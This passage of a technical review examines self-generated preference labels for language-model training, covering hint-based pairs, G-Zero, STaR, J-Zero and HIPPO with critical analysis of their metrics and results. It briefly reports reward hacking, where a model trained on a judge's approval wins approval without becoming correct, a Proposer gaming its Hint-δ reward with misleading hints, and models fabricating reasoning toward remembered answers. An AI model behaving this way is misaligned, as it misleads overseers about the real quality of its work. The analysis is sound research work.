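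$$R = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, p_+)}{\pi(y_w \mid x, p_-)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, p_+)}{\pi(y_l \mid x, p_-)}$$

Here p₊ and p₋ are the positive and negative prompts. The score is high when the positive prompt raises the probability of the chosen response much more than that of the rejected one. The score is the difference between the two responses' implied rewards, calculated explicitly. The model only has to compute the probability of each response under each prompt, not write a verdict.

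The score then enters the DPO loss as a target for how far apart training should move the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\,] - \beta_1 R\big)$$

Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1 and β₁ to 0.2, and limited R to between −40 and 40. A pair with a score of 30 gets a strong push until the difference in shifts is around 60. A pair with a score of −10 starts at 12% of the maximum push, compared with 50% in ordinary DPO. The label never flips, but a pair whose responses look swapped has little influence.

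For pairs written by Llama-2-7B, the sign of the score matched GPT-4's preference 77.4% of the time. When the models instead judged the same pairs by writing their choice, Llama-2-7B matched GPT-4 55.5% of the time and Llama-2-70B 64.9%. On responses from an existing data set, the 7B model's score matched GPT-4 only 53.8% of the time. The score is therefore useful only for text that the model wrote itself, which includes both responses in a hint-based pair.

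Adding the score improved results moderately. On safety questions, GPT-4 preferred the full method to a version without the score in 30% of comparisons, preferred the version without it in 17%, and called the rest ties. Sampling both responses from one prompt instead of contrasting prompts reduced quality more, with the full method winning 53% of comparisons and losing 24%. DLMA also beat the method of Yang and colleagues by 43% to 25% on these questions, but DLMA used DPO instead of PPO, and in a separate test DPO beat PPO by 42% to 15%.

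The trained model also beat the original model given the positive prompt, by 47% to 18%. This agrees with the calculation for two contrasting hints, in which training shifts the model further than the good hint does.

The score can identify a response that doesn't fit its prompt. But because it is built from implied rewards, it shares their inability to detect a bad hint, which makes the prompt itself ask for the wrong thing.

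### Refusals produced by a system prompt

A more recent use of prompt-based labels needs only one special instruction. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. They wanted preference pairs that would teach the model to refuse unsafe requests. For the chosen responses, they compared a collection of refusals written by people with responses from the model itself, given a system prompt that induced it to refuse.

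Li and colleagues chose the model's own refusals over human-written ones. The human-written refusals had high perplexity (the model gave their wording a low probability), and training towards them made the model refuse too often and lose existing abilities. Li and colleagues say the self-generated refusals avoided both problems, but they give no figures for the comparison.

Their example suggests another possible reason. When asked how to create a harmful computer virus, the human writer apologises, declines to answer for now and invites another question. That reply would fit any request, so making the model more likely to produce it could easily lead to refusals of harmless questions. The model's own refusal is specific to the request because it mentions computer viruses.

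This arrangement is very close to hint-based labelling, since the chosen response comes from a prompt with extra text that is absent in later use. It also breaks the matched-wording rule, but the label is safer than most because the system prompt specifies exactly the behaviour that makes the response better. The label could still be wrong if a harmless question got into the set, because the same system prompt would produce a refusal and the rule would mark it as preferred.

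### Labels based on which model wrote the response

Another way to label pairs without comparing the responses is to generate them with two models of different strength and always prefer the stronger model's response. Both models can receive the same prompt, so there are no separate prompts whose wording must match. But these labels rely on the stronger model being better in general, whereas prompt-based labels rely on a single model following an instruction or benefiting from a hint.

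In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) ranked five combinations of model and prompt. Their system, ALMoST, assumed that responses improve with larger models and with more and better example conversations in the prompt. The prompt mattered more than model size. In 160 comparisons with a fixed opponent, a 7B model with carefully written examples won 52, while a 30B model with more examples of ordinary quality won 39.

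Kim and colleagues admit that their assumptions are "often wrong" for individual pairs. Filtering out pairs whose chosen response was very short or contained phrases such as "I don't know" raised the reward model's agreement with human preferences from 55.5% to 65.2%. Always choosing the longer response would have given 59.4%.

Geng and colleagues had more success using model size alone. They paired responses from a 3B and a 1.5B Qwen model, always labeled the 3B model's response as preferred, and trained an 8B model on these pairs. The 8B model was initially about as good as the 3B model, and its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the 8B model instead on a well-known data set built for it, with responses from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0.

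The labels agreed with GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of the pairs. Replacing them with GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, so correcting the apparent errors brought no overall benefit. This is encouraging for hint-based labels, which also contain errors. But training a model to prefer the better of two responses doesn't always help. Preferring a 72B model's responses to those of a 14B or 32B model made the 8B model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses were so much better than the 8B model's own that lowering their probabilities, as DPO often does, removed good behaviour. Hint-based pairs are less prone to this problem because the model wrote the rejected response itself, unassisted.

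They also prove a result for a simple linear classifier, the student, that learns to prefer the labels of a more accurate teacher to those of a less accurate one. The student can improve even if it is already better than both teachers, as long as the difference between them doesn't reinforce the student's errors too strongly. If the rejected labels come from the student itself, as they would with hints, their formula implies that this condition holds whenever the student starts out better than chance and the teacher behind the preferred labels is more accurate than the student. It would then be enough for hints to improve accuracy on average, given enough input dimensions and the right amount of training. But the theorem assumes that each teacher applies one fixed rule to every question, while a hint written for a single question can change the model's answer without giving it a rule it could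 use on others.

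## Hints the model writes for itself: the G-Zero system

If people write a hint for every question, the hints may cost more than the labels they replace. In G-Zero, which Huang and colleagues released in May 2026, a language model writes both the questions and the hints. No person, judge model or verifier takes part in the training.

G-Zero doesn't use a judge because a model can learn to win a judge's approval without getting better. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a 4B model trained with a judge's approval as its reward. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the share of answers that the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%.

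*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system with the same first author, avoids the judge in another way. One copy of a model invents problems that another copy can only just solve. The solving copy makes several attempts and treats its most common answer as the right one. That works for the counting question, where many attempts end in the same number, but not for the eulogy, because no two eulogies are alike enough to count as the same answer. G-Zero replaces the vote with a preference for the assisted response.

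### One round of training

G-Zero has two models, which start out as copies of the same one. The Proposer writes questions with hints, and the Generator answers them. A round goes like this:

1. The Proposer writes a batch of questions, each with a hint.
2. The Generator answers each question without the hint. Hint-δ measures how much less likely this response becomes when the prompt includes the hint.
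3. Reinforcement learning makes the Proposer more likely to write questions and hints with a high δ, minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions.
4. The Proposer, now trained, writes about 2,000 new questions with hints. The Generator answers each one twice, with the hint and without it.
5. A filter keeps the half of the pairs with the lower δ and removes pairs with obvious defects.
6. Length-normalized DPO trains the Generator to prefer the assisted responses. The reference model is a frozen copy of the Generator from the start of the round.

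The Proposer is prompted to write a challenging request that a real user might make, plus a short hint that leads to a noticeably better response. The prompt lists kinds of tasks, such as emails, career advice and small programs, and limits mathematics and logic to about one request in six. The hint may guide the approach but must not give away the full answer.

The prompt also contains two examples. One is a request to explain the Kalman filter (a method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements) without control-theory jargon. The hint is to present the filter as "recursive Bayesian least-squares on a noisy dynamical system", then start from a simple GPS example. Starting with GPS is good advice, but the quoted phrase is the kind of jargon the answer was supposed to avoid, so even a hint the researchers chose to include in the prompt can conflict with its question.

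The Proposer's reward for a question x with a hint h is

$$r(x,h) = \delta - 0.03 \cdot \max\left(0,\ \frac{|h|-200}{100}\right) - \frac{|C|}{|B|}$$

where |h| is the length of the hint in characters, |B| is the number of questions in the batch and |C| is the number that closely resemble this one, including the question itself. Two questions count as similar if they share enough word sequences. Output in the wrong format gets −1, less the repetition penalty, without any calculation of δ. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the rewards within a group of outputs and makes the above-average ones more likely.

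These penalties are large compared with δ, which averaged about 0.05 among the pairs that Huang and colleagues kept from the first round on one of their models. A hint of 300 characters loses 0.03, and a question whose near-copies fill a tenth of the batch loses 0.1. However, the repetition penalty applies only to the questions, so the Proposer can attach the same odd instruction to every one of them without increasing that penalty.

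The Generator writes no assisted response while the Proposer trains, so the Proposer's reward can't depend on whether its hint led to a better answer.

Assisted responses appear only in step 4, and the checks for defects in step 5 apply mainly to them. The checks remove responses under 100 or over 10,000 characters, very repetitive text, and responses that start by copying the question or contain role labels such as "Assistant:". They also remove pairs in which the assisted response is much longer than the other one. They catch broken text, but not wrong or unhelpful text. The resulting data set is small, with 730 pairs in the first round on Qwen3-8B-Base, the model with the average δ of 0.05.

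### What Hint-δ measures

Let y be the unassisted response, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T. Hint-δ is the average drop in their log-probabilities when the prompt includes the hint:

$$\delta(x,h,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here y_{<t} stands for the tokens before y_t. The model doesn't write anything new for this calculation. It only rescores the text it has already written. For a response of four tokens, the numbers might be:

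| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Log-probability without the hint** | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| **Log-probability with the hint** | −0.7 | −2.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −3.6 |
| **Drop** | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The total drop is 1.6, so δ = 1.6/4 = 0.4. Most of the drop comes from the second token, whose probability falls from 37% to 14%.

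A δ of 0.4 would be very high in practice. At the more typical 0.05, each token becomes about 5% less likely on average. Over 200 tokens, the total log-probability falls by 10, which makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely.

A hint can raise δ without helping the Generator, because δ is minus the unassisted response's implied reward per token, and that reward has no term for quality. Huang and colleagues claim that δ is large only when the question is hard for the Generator and the hint supplies knowledge or reasoning that the Generator lacks. They are partly right, since a hint that has no effect on the model gives a δ of zero.

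One way for the Proposer to raise δ is to mislead the Generator. Suppose the Generator has correctly derived 400 for the counting question, and the hint is "The answer is 500." If the hint shifts the Generator toward 500, its original derivation becomes much less likely and δ goes up, so the Proposer is rewarded for undermining a correct answer.

A change of format can do the same. The instruction "Answer in French" makes nearly every token of an English response less likely, even for a question as easy as 2 + 2. *H²SD* (2026), which studies a related form of self-distillation, reports a milder version of this effect. Adding an instruction to rephrase changed the token scores of a correct response, although its text was the same.

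A very useful hint can also have a low δ. For example, a 200-token derivation might have a single wrong number, and a hint might lower the probability of that token from 0.9 to 0.01 without affecting the others. The total drop in log-probability is 4.5, so δ is only about 0.02. Averaging over tokens favours hints about style, because a change of style affects most tokens while a correction may affect only a few.

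If we ignore the division by length, the average of δ over the Generator's unassisted responses can't be negative for any hint. Training the Proposer to raise δ therefore rewards hints that change the Generator's behaviour, whether they make its responses better or worse.

Dividing by length is meant to stop the Proposer from getting a higher reward by asking for long answers. In a first-round pool of 1,824 pairs, Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.41 between δ and the length of the unassisted response, which they take as a sign that the division removed the length bias. But an unbiased measure would have a correlation near zero. The negative value suggests that the bias has reversed, so the Proposer could now gain by asking questions with short answers.

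### Why the filter keeps the lower half

The Proposer learns to raise δ, and then the filter discards the half of the pairs with the highest δ. Huang and colleagues see the two steps as complementary because the Proposer's training produces questions on which hints make a difference, and the filter picks the pairs that suit DPO.

They prefer a low δ because they expect pairs with a small gap between the responses to teach finer distinctions than pairs with an obvious winner. They also argue that a high δ means the assisted response is far from anything the Generator would write unaided, so training towards it could be unstable. They suspect that hints with a high δ give away the answer more often, but they don't report checking the hints for this.

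In experiments by Xiao and colleagues on other preference data, pairs with a small gap between their reward model scores did poorly. This is only indirect evidence against the filter, because δ doesn't measure a difference in quality.

The argument about distance also has a gap, because δ describes the unassisted response and not the assisted one. Suppose the unassisted response is a 40-token argument for the answer 500, and a hint lowers the probability of that answer from 0.6 to 0.001. If the hint doesn't otherwise change the wording, the response's log-probability drops by log 600, or 6.4, and dividing by 40 tokens gives a δ of 0.16. The filter would probably discard this pair, even though the correction would be easy to learn, since the assisted response would be a derivation of 400, an answer the Generator already produced 40% of the time without help.

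Huang and colleagues tested other filters on the first round of Qwen3-8B-Base. "Chat" is AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. "Math" is the average score on two competition tests, AIME24 and AIME25.

| Pairs kept, by δ | Chat | IFEval | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (base model)** | 8.94 | 52.78 | 8.81 | 33.95 |
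| **Lower half** | 9.07 | 53.03 | 11.78 | 34.96 |
| **Middle 60%** | 9.07 | 51.82 | 12.54 | 34.40 |
| **Upper half** | 9.68 | 51.97 | 10.37 | 34.04 |
| **All** | 9.10 | 53.08 | 10.58 | 34.65 |

The average counts IFEval four times and Math twice. (For the middle 60%, the columns actually give 34.49 and not the printed 34.40.)

Keeping the lower half beat keeping everything by 0.31 points, entirely because of mathematics. The unfiltered data did very slightly better on the other two tests. Even the upper half, which should have made training unstable, left the model marginally above where it started, and it gave the best result on chat, the kind of task G-Zero is designed for. Huang and colleagues describe the lower half only as the most balanced choice they tested, and the differences are so small that I wouldn't put much weight on even that.

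### Results on two models

Huang and colleagues ran two rounds on Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pretrained, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. They compared G-Zero with R-Zero. The IFEval column here is the mean of four scores, and the last column is the average Huang and colleagues report.

| | AlpacaEval | IFEval | AIME24 | AIME25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
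| **Qwen3-8B-Base** | 8.94 | 52.78 | 10.42 | 7.19 | 33.95 |
| **Qwen, R-Zero** | 8.04 | 47.96 | 14.92 | 13.34 | 32.59 |
| **Qwen, G-Zero round 1** | 9.07 | 53.03 | 12.19 | 11.36 | 34.96 |
| **Qwen, G-Zero round 2** | 8.47 | 54.00 | 11.15 | 12.40 | 35.43 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | 24.12 | 67.23 | 5.94 | 0.42 | 42.77 |
| **Llama, R-Zero** | 21.74 | 64.77 | 5.07 | 0.34 | 40.89 |
| **Llama, G-Zero round 1** | 23.88 | 67.57 | 6.35 | 1.04 | 43.08 |
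| **Llama, G-Zero round 2** | 27.86 | 68.01 | 6.77 | 0.63 | 43.90 |

The averages rise by 1.48 points for Qwen and 1.13 for Llama. Half of Qwen's gain comes from AIME25, and nearly half of Llama's comes from AlpacaEval.

Each figure comes from a single training run, without a confidence interval. Huang and colleagues say that doing three runs for each would have roughly tripled their computing bill of about $2,000. They also warn that each AIME test has only 30 problems, which gives a standard error of about 8 points at an accuracy of 30%. At an accuracy of 10%, the same formula gives 5.5 points, about as large as Qwen's gain of 5.21 on AIME25. The formula overstates the uncertainty because each score averages 32 answers per problem and both models face the same problems. However, it leaves out the variation between training runs.

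That variation can be large. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports a rerun of R-Zero on the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base. The AIME25 score was 8.12 before training and 7.08, 7.71 and 4.17 after three successive rounds.

The comparison with R-Zero also depends on how the scores are averaged. Four of the seven scores come from IFEval, which grades the same responses strictly and loosely, both by prompt and by single instruction. If each of the four benchmarks counts once, Qwen's average rises from 19.83 to 21.50 with G-Zero and to 21.07 with R-Zero. R-Zero then improves Qwen by 1.2 points, whereas it lowers the seven-score average by 1.4. On Llama, R-Zero scores below the original model with either average.

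G-Zero is meant for open-ended tasks, but Qwen's score on AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test here, fell slightly while its mathematics scores rose. Mathematics made up 9.6% of the training pairs and code 9.0%, compared with 30.2% for advice and 17.4% for writing. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model learned logical structure from open-ended tasks and applied it to mathematics.

A simpler possible explanation is that a model fresh from pretraining often answers in a disorderly way, and training on almost any tidy responses might teach it to stay on the problem and finish with a clear answer. The first 100 pairs alone brought 1.24 of the 2.97 points that Qwen gained in mathematics in round 1, and 100 pairs is very little data for learning how to reason. Llama, which had already learned to answer questions, gained less than a point on each AIME test. A run with random labels, or with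 hints written for other questions, could distinguish between the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues report neither.

Llama's rise from 24.12 to 27.86 on AlpacaEval is the most encouraging result, because AlpacaEval tests the kind of task G-Zero is intended for and has 805 questions. The score dropped slightly in the first round, and all of the gain came in the second.

### A rerun by other researchers

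Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) reran G-Zero and R-Zero to compare them with their own system, J-Zero. J-Zero does use a judge, a reward model that scores the responses and trains alongside the other models. "Checkable" below covers mathematics, general reasoning and IFEval, and "open-ended" covers AlpacaEval and two tests that include creative writing.

| | Before training | R-Zero | G-Zero | J-Zero |
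|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B-Base, checkable** | 44.91 | 49.64 | 47.41 | 54.38 |
| **Qwen3-4B-Base, open-ended** | 9.58 | 12.66 | 10.89 | 20.81 |
| **Qwen3-8B-Base, checkable** | 50.67 | 54.99 | 53.07 | 58.55 |
| **Qwen3-8B-Base, open-ended** | 13.23 | 15.54 | 15.31 | 23.41 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, checkable** | 44.13 | 44.91 | 43.94 | 46.02 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, open-ended** | 16.97 | 17.05 | 16.20 | 17.32 |

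G-Zero improved both Qwen models, so its gains on Qwen extend beyond the original experiments. But it scored lower than R-Zero in every row, including the open-ended tests, for which R-Zero's majority vote is badly suited. It also made the small Llama model slightly worse.

Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, but Chu and colleagues made some effort to be fair to G-Zero. They kept its original training settings after finding that two of their own settings lowered its scores. For every method, they also chose the last version before the benchmark average began to fall, which makes all the results look somewhat better than they would in ordinary use.

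The two teams disagree about how R-Zero affects the IFEval score of Qwen3-8B-Base. Huang and colleagues found that it lowered the score from 52.78 to 47.96, while Chu and colleagues found that it raised the score from 54.70 to 59.06. This disagreement is much larger than any difference on IFEval between G-Zero and the untrained model in the original paper. On their project page, R-Zero's developers, Huang, Yu and colleagues, had reported wider benefits for this model, with a gain of 3.81 points on general reasoning.

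J-Zero's large lead over G-Zero comes from its judge as well as its method. The judge starts as a finished reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, so J-Zero benefits from preference data that G-Zero doesn't use. With that judge frozen, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.37 on the open-ended tests, which accounts for just over half of the lead. Doing without a judge removes one source of error, but it also means losing what the judge learned from its training data.

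### Collapse in the third round

Huang and colleagues stopped at two rounds because a third round on Llama failed. The filter rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs because the Generator's responses had become shorter than the 100-character minimum. By their account, the round-2 Generator wrote these responses, and it has the best scores in their results. It evidently handled ordinary prompts, so it may have been this terse only on the Proposer's third-round questions, though they don't say whether it was.

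They attribute the problem partly to the Proposer. Once the Generator had learned the easy improvements, the Proposer kept raising δ with increasingly odd hints that changed the Generator's probabilities without giving it useful information. The French hint illustrates this weakness of δ.

The median δ was higher in round 2 than in round 1. The G-Zero paper interprets this as an arms race in which the Generator had improved, so the Proposer had to write more demanding questions and better hints. But odd hints would also raise the median, and δ alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

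Length normalization probably made the problem worse, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. It gives each token in a 20-token response five times the weight of a token in a 100-token response, so the same average change per token counts just as much in a very short response. The filter on relative length also favors short responses, because it excludes only long assisted ones. Short unassisted responses tend to have a higher δ, so the Proposer tends to be rewarded for asking for them.

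Chu and colleagues observed a milder version of this decline. In their experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base, G-Zero and R-Zero both peaked in the second round and then got worse, while J-Zero improved through all ten rounds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study for the claim that this kind of training collapses unless something controls which data enter the training set and something ties the reward to reality. G-Zero's filter partly controls the data, but nothing ties δ to anything outside the two models.

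### The theorem assumes accurate labels

Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealized version of G-Zero. Suppose that the true quality of a response is a linear function of some fixed list of features, and that the Proposer's questions and hints expose enough of the differences that matter. Then, after enough rounds, at least one of the trained models is close to the best model of its kind. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the remaining gap is at most

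$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\eta}$$

More data can make ε arbitrarily small, but it doesn't reduce the other term, η, which measures the harm done by wrong labels. If η is 0.04, the guarantee still allows a gap of around 0.2 after any amount of training.

The theorem assumes η rather than showing that it is small, so it does not support the labelling rule. The proof never uses the formula for δ, and it treats the filter as an arbitrary rule for keeping or discarding pairs. It would apply equally to a filter that kept the upper half or chose pairs at random, with whatever η resulted. The theorem does show that, under its other assumptions, accurate labels and varied questions are enough for the training to work.

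A small η is also hard to reconcile with the reason for keeping pairs with a low δ. In the proof, the correct label for a pair is a random draw from the Bradley-Terry model, and G-Zero's label is wrong whenever the draw favours the unassisted response. That happens in 5% of pairs if the assisted response is better by 3 units of reward, and in 45% if it is better by only 0.2. Low noise therefore requires clear winners, but Huang and colleagues keep the half of the pairs with the lower δ because they expect those pairs to be close.

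The idealized version also trains on the pairs from all rounds together and measures every model against one fixed reference, while the real system trains only on the current round's pairs and makes a new reference model each round. The guarantee applies to the best round but doesn't show which round that is, so one would still need a test to find out when to stop.

### How often is the assisted response better?

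Huang and colleagues publish benchmark scores, values of δ and two example pairs, but they don't measure how often the response marked as chosen is the better one.

One example is a request for a slogan for eco-friendly diapers. The unassisted response lists ten, including the garbled "Eco-Friendly, Eco-Friendly, and Still Gentle." The assisted response offers one, "Soft on Skin, Kind to Earth", and explains it. Since the request was for a single slogan, the label seems right. But the hint mostly repeats the request, so the improvement may be due more to chance than to the hint.

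The other example is an email pitching school art programmes to a busy, businesslike reader. The hint is to include an anecdote or statistic, present the money as an investment, and give measurable outcomes. The assisted email does all of this and is livelier than the unassisted one. It is also somewhat longer, although the request was for something concise, and it ends with a note to the user about customizing the text. Most people would probably still prefer it. Huang and colleagues present it as a success because it follows the hint, which is not quite the same as answering the request better.

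Comparable labels can start out decent and become less accurate as a method's questions get harder. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated accuracy of R-Zero's majority-vote answers falls from 79% to 63% during training.

The check by Chu and colleagues is more relevant, because J-Zero's judge also learns from labels set by how the responses were produced. For one type of pair, a model splits a task into three to five subtasks, the Solver (J-Zero's counterpart to the Generator) answers each one, and the first model combines the answers. J-Zero always labels the combined response as better than the Solver's direct one. As with hints, the model gets help with only one of the two responses.

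Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, compare the two responses in both orders, and left out ties. In the first round it preferred the combined response only 21.1% of the time, so nearly four in five labels contradicted its judgment. The combined response won less than half of the comparisons until the fourth round, and later won 70% to 80%. Their explanation is that splitting up a task helps only once the Solver can reliably handle the parts. In the other type of pair, the Solver's response is labeled as better than one from the model that writes the questions. Claude's agreement with those labels began at 87.9% and fell to about 66%.

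Following a hint is easier than combining several partial answers, so G-Zero's labels may be much better than that. But the model in Chu and colleagues' check, Qwen3-4B-Base, is a smaller relative of the one in G-Zero, and help that sounded obviously useful made its responses worse at first. Running the same comparison on G-Zero's 730 first-round pairs would take little effort, and for the roughly 70 mathematics questions among them, someone could check the answers directly.

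## The correct answer as a hint: rationale-based training

When a question has a known answer, the simplest hint is the answer itself. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows a language model the answer, has it write reasoning that leads to that answer, then trains it on the reasoning as if it had never seen the answer. Hint-based labelling likewise generates its chosen responses with a hint, then removes the hint for training.

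STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, starts with a set of questions and their answers, but no worked solutions apart from about ten examples. Each round has four steps:

1. The model answers every question, writing out its reasoning (a rationale) before the answer. The examples in the prompt show it the format.
2. A check keeps the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the right answer, and the model writes a new rationale. The check keeps this one too if it ends in that answer.
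4. The answers come out of the prompts, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on everything the check kept. This copy starts the next round.

The third step is rationalization, in which the model writes reasoning towards an answer it has been given. In multiple-choice questions, the hint is the word "CORRECT" next to the right option. Without this step, questions the model can't solve never contribute to its training, and the model stops improving once it fails to solve any new ones.

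### What rationalization added

Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, each with five options, and GSM8K has school math word problems.

| Accuracy (%) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples in the prompt, no training** | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| **Trained to give only the answer** | 60.0 | 5.8 |
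| **STaR without rationalization** | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| **STaR with rationalization** | 72.5 | 10.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the model's own correct rationales. Rationalization added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA. This brought GPT-J within half a point of a GPT-3 model thirty times its size that was trained on the answers alone. On GSM8K, rationalization added 0.6 points, or about 8 of the 1,319 test questions, and the run that used it was also ten rounds longer.

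The GSM8K result is weak evidence about rationalization because the step contributed so little data. Only 0.5% of the training questions, around 37 of 7,473, had a rationale from step 3, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA. GPT-J failed most of the GSM8K training questions, so apparently it usually couldn't write reasoning that ended in the right number even when that number was in the prompt.

The effect was clearest in arithmetic, where the model added two numbers of up to five digits by writing out each step. One round with rationalization raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. The model could then learn several lengths at once, whereas without rationalization it had to get good at one length before improving on the next. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy overall, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on the sums without the steps.

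Addition also suits the method because wrong steps nearly always produce a wrong sum, although Zelikman and colleagues note that this link was less reliable when the model had seen the answer. In CommonsenseQA, a guess is right 20% of the time regardless of the reasoning, and some rationales merely claimed that the question implied the answer.

### One response or two

STaR and hint-based labelling differ in how they treat the responses:

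| | STaR with rationalization | Hint-based preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Responses per question in training** | One | Two |
| **When the model gets a hint** | After it fails | Always |
| **Correctness filter** | Final answer must be right | None |
| **Wrong unassisted response** | Discarded | Rejected response |
| **Right unassisted response** | Kept for training | Still the rejected response |
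| **Wrong assisted response** | Discarded | Still the chosen response |

On questions where the hint is used, the two methods have similar targets. Ideally, both imitating unfiltered assisted responses and DPO at β = 1 would reproduce A, the model's behaviour with the hint. STaR's filter restricts this target to correct answers. The rejected response matters more when β is lower, or when there is too little data to reach the ideal. If the model gave the wrong answer 500, DPO trains directly against the derivation that led to it, while STaR can only make a better derivation more likely.

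Later methods use failed attempts without giving hints. *Self-Explore* (2024) pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem. *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) restarts the model from an intermediate step of a correct solution, at a higher temperature, and keeps the continuations that end in a wrong answer. The correct and incorrect solutions in each pair share their opening steps, so the pair shows roughly where the mistake began.

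*Step-Controlled DPO* and *Self-Explore* both rely on the final answer to tell good reasoning from bad. *Step-Controlled DPO* justifies this by arguing that wrong solutions rarely reach the right answer, but *Self-Explore* warns that this argument fails for multiple-choice questions. It also fails for numerical questions if the prompt contains the answer.

### Invalid steps that end in 400

Given the hint "The answer is 400", a model might answer the counting question with "Of the 999 numbers, 499 are even, which leaves 500. There are 100 multiples of 10, and removing them leaves 400." But the multiples of 10 are even, so the first step already removed them, and there are only 99 of them below 1,000. The two errors happen to produce 400. With 3 and 5 in place of 2 and 5, the same method gives 600, but the right answer is 533.

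The labelling rule marks this hint-assisted response as chosen, even if the unassisted response derived 400 correctly. STaR's filter would also keep it, though under STaR the model would generate it only after failing without the hint.

Suppose that 39% of unassisted responses reach 400 by sound reasoning, 1% reach it by unsound reasoning, and 60% end in another number. Suppose also that the answer hint makes every response end in 400, but half of them unsoundly. The last column gives the reward implied by hint-based labels, log A/U:

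| | Unassisted | With the answer hint | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound, ends in 400** | 39% | 50% | 0.25 |
| **Unsound, ends in 400** | 1% | 50% | 3.9 |
| **Ends in another number** | 60% | 0% | −∞ |

Checking the final answer works well on the unassisted responses, since 97.5% of those it accepts are sound. It also accepts every hint-assisted response, but half of those are unsound. The preference labels also look perfect when judged by final answers, because the chosen response never has a wrong one. But the implied reward is much higher for unsound derivations of 400 than for sound ones, because unsound ones are so rare without the hint. The ideal model reasons unsoundly half the time at β = 1 and 97.5% of the time at β = 0.5, yet a verifier would accept all its answers to this question in both cases.

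Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at a higher temperature as a substitute for rationalization. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the models trained on them did worse. In arithmetic, the models' written steps eventually became meaningless.

### Hints about the mistake

*Incorporating Hints to Guide LLM Training for Mathematical Problem Solving* also uses the answer to help a model find its mistakes. In its method, GuidedDPO, the model checks its own attempt against the standard answer, gives itself hints about the errors and tries again. It often needs only a few hints to produce a correct answer. For a model that answered 500 to the counting question, the hint might be "You left in the odd multiples of 5."

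A pair made from the failed and corrected attempts would be safer than an ordinary hint-based pair. The known answer confirms which attempt is right. The model still has to work out the answer because this hint doesn't contain the number 400. A hint such as "You should have got 400" would bring back the original problem.

### HIPPO reverses the label

*To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) uses answer hints for the opposite purpose, to produce examples of bad reasoning. It addresses models that have already seen their reinforcement learning questions in earlier training. Such a model may remember an answer and make up the reasoning, and a verifier will reward it anyway.

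Their method, HIPPO (Hint-Injected Pairwise Policy Optimization), imitates this behaviour by putting the answer in the prompt. Whenever an unassisted response is right, a judge compares it with eight responses that the same model wrote after seeing the answer. The unassisted response earns a bonus of 0.25 if it wins more than half of the comparisons. A right answer is worth 1, so correctness still matters most.

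The judge is a general 4B language model with a comparison prompt. Lin and colleagues avoided training a specialized judge because that would require labelled preference data. They tested the model by having it rank sets of eight responses, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to determine which were good. The response it ranked first was good 84.7% of the time.

For the main experiment, they deliberately created the problem by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 5,000 questions from mathematics or medicine, mostly with only the final answers. They then ran reinforcement learning on the same questions. After training on mathematics, HIPPO averaged 55.5%, compared with 54.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. In medicine the averages were 55.4% and 53.0%, but more than four fifths of that gain came from two of the six tests, on genetics and molecular biology. Comparing unassisted responses with each other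 instead of with hinted ones gave 53.4% in mathematics and 49.9% in medicine, so the hinted responses seem useful for comparison.

One of their examples shows the behaviour they want to prevent. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model chose the right option on a medical question about whooping cough but named the wrong bacterium. It then claimed that this bacterium has the correct one's toxin mechanism and is isolated using the correct one's growth medium.

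If HIPPO's preferences are correct, many hint-based labels are backwards when the hint is the answer. If unassisted accuracy is 40% and the hint always works, both responses are right in 40% of pairs. Hint-based labelling prefers the assisted response in all of these pairs, while HIPPO would usually prefer the unassisted one. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary models, because Lin and colleagues had trained theirs to recall answers without the reasoning. HIPPO also doesn't compare the responses when the unassisted one is wrong, which is when STaR uses the hint.

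### Hinted rollouts in reinforcement learning

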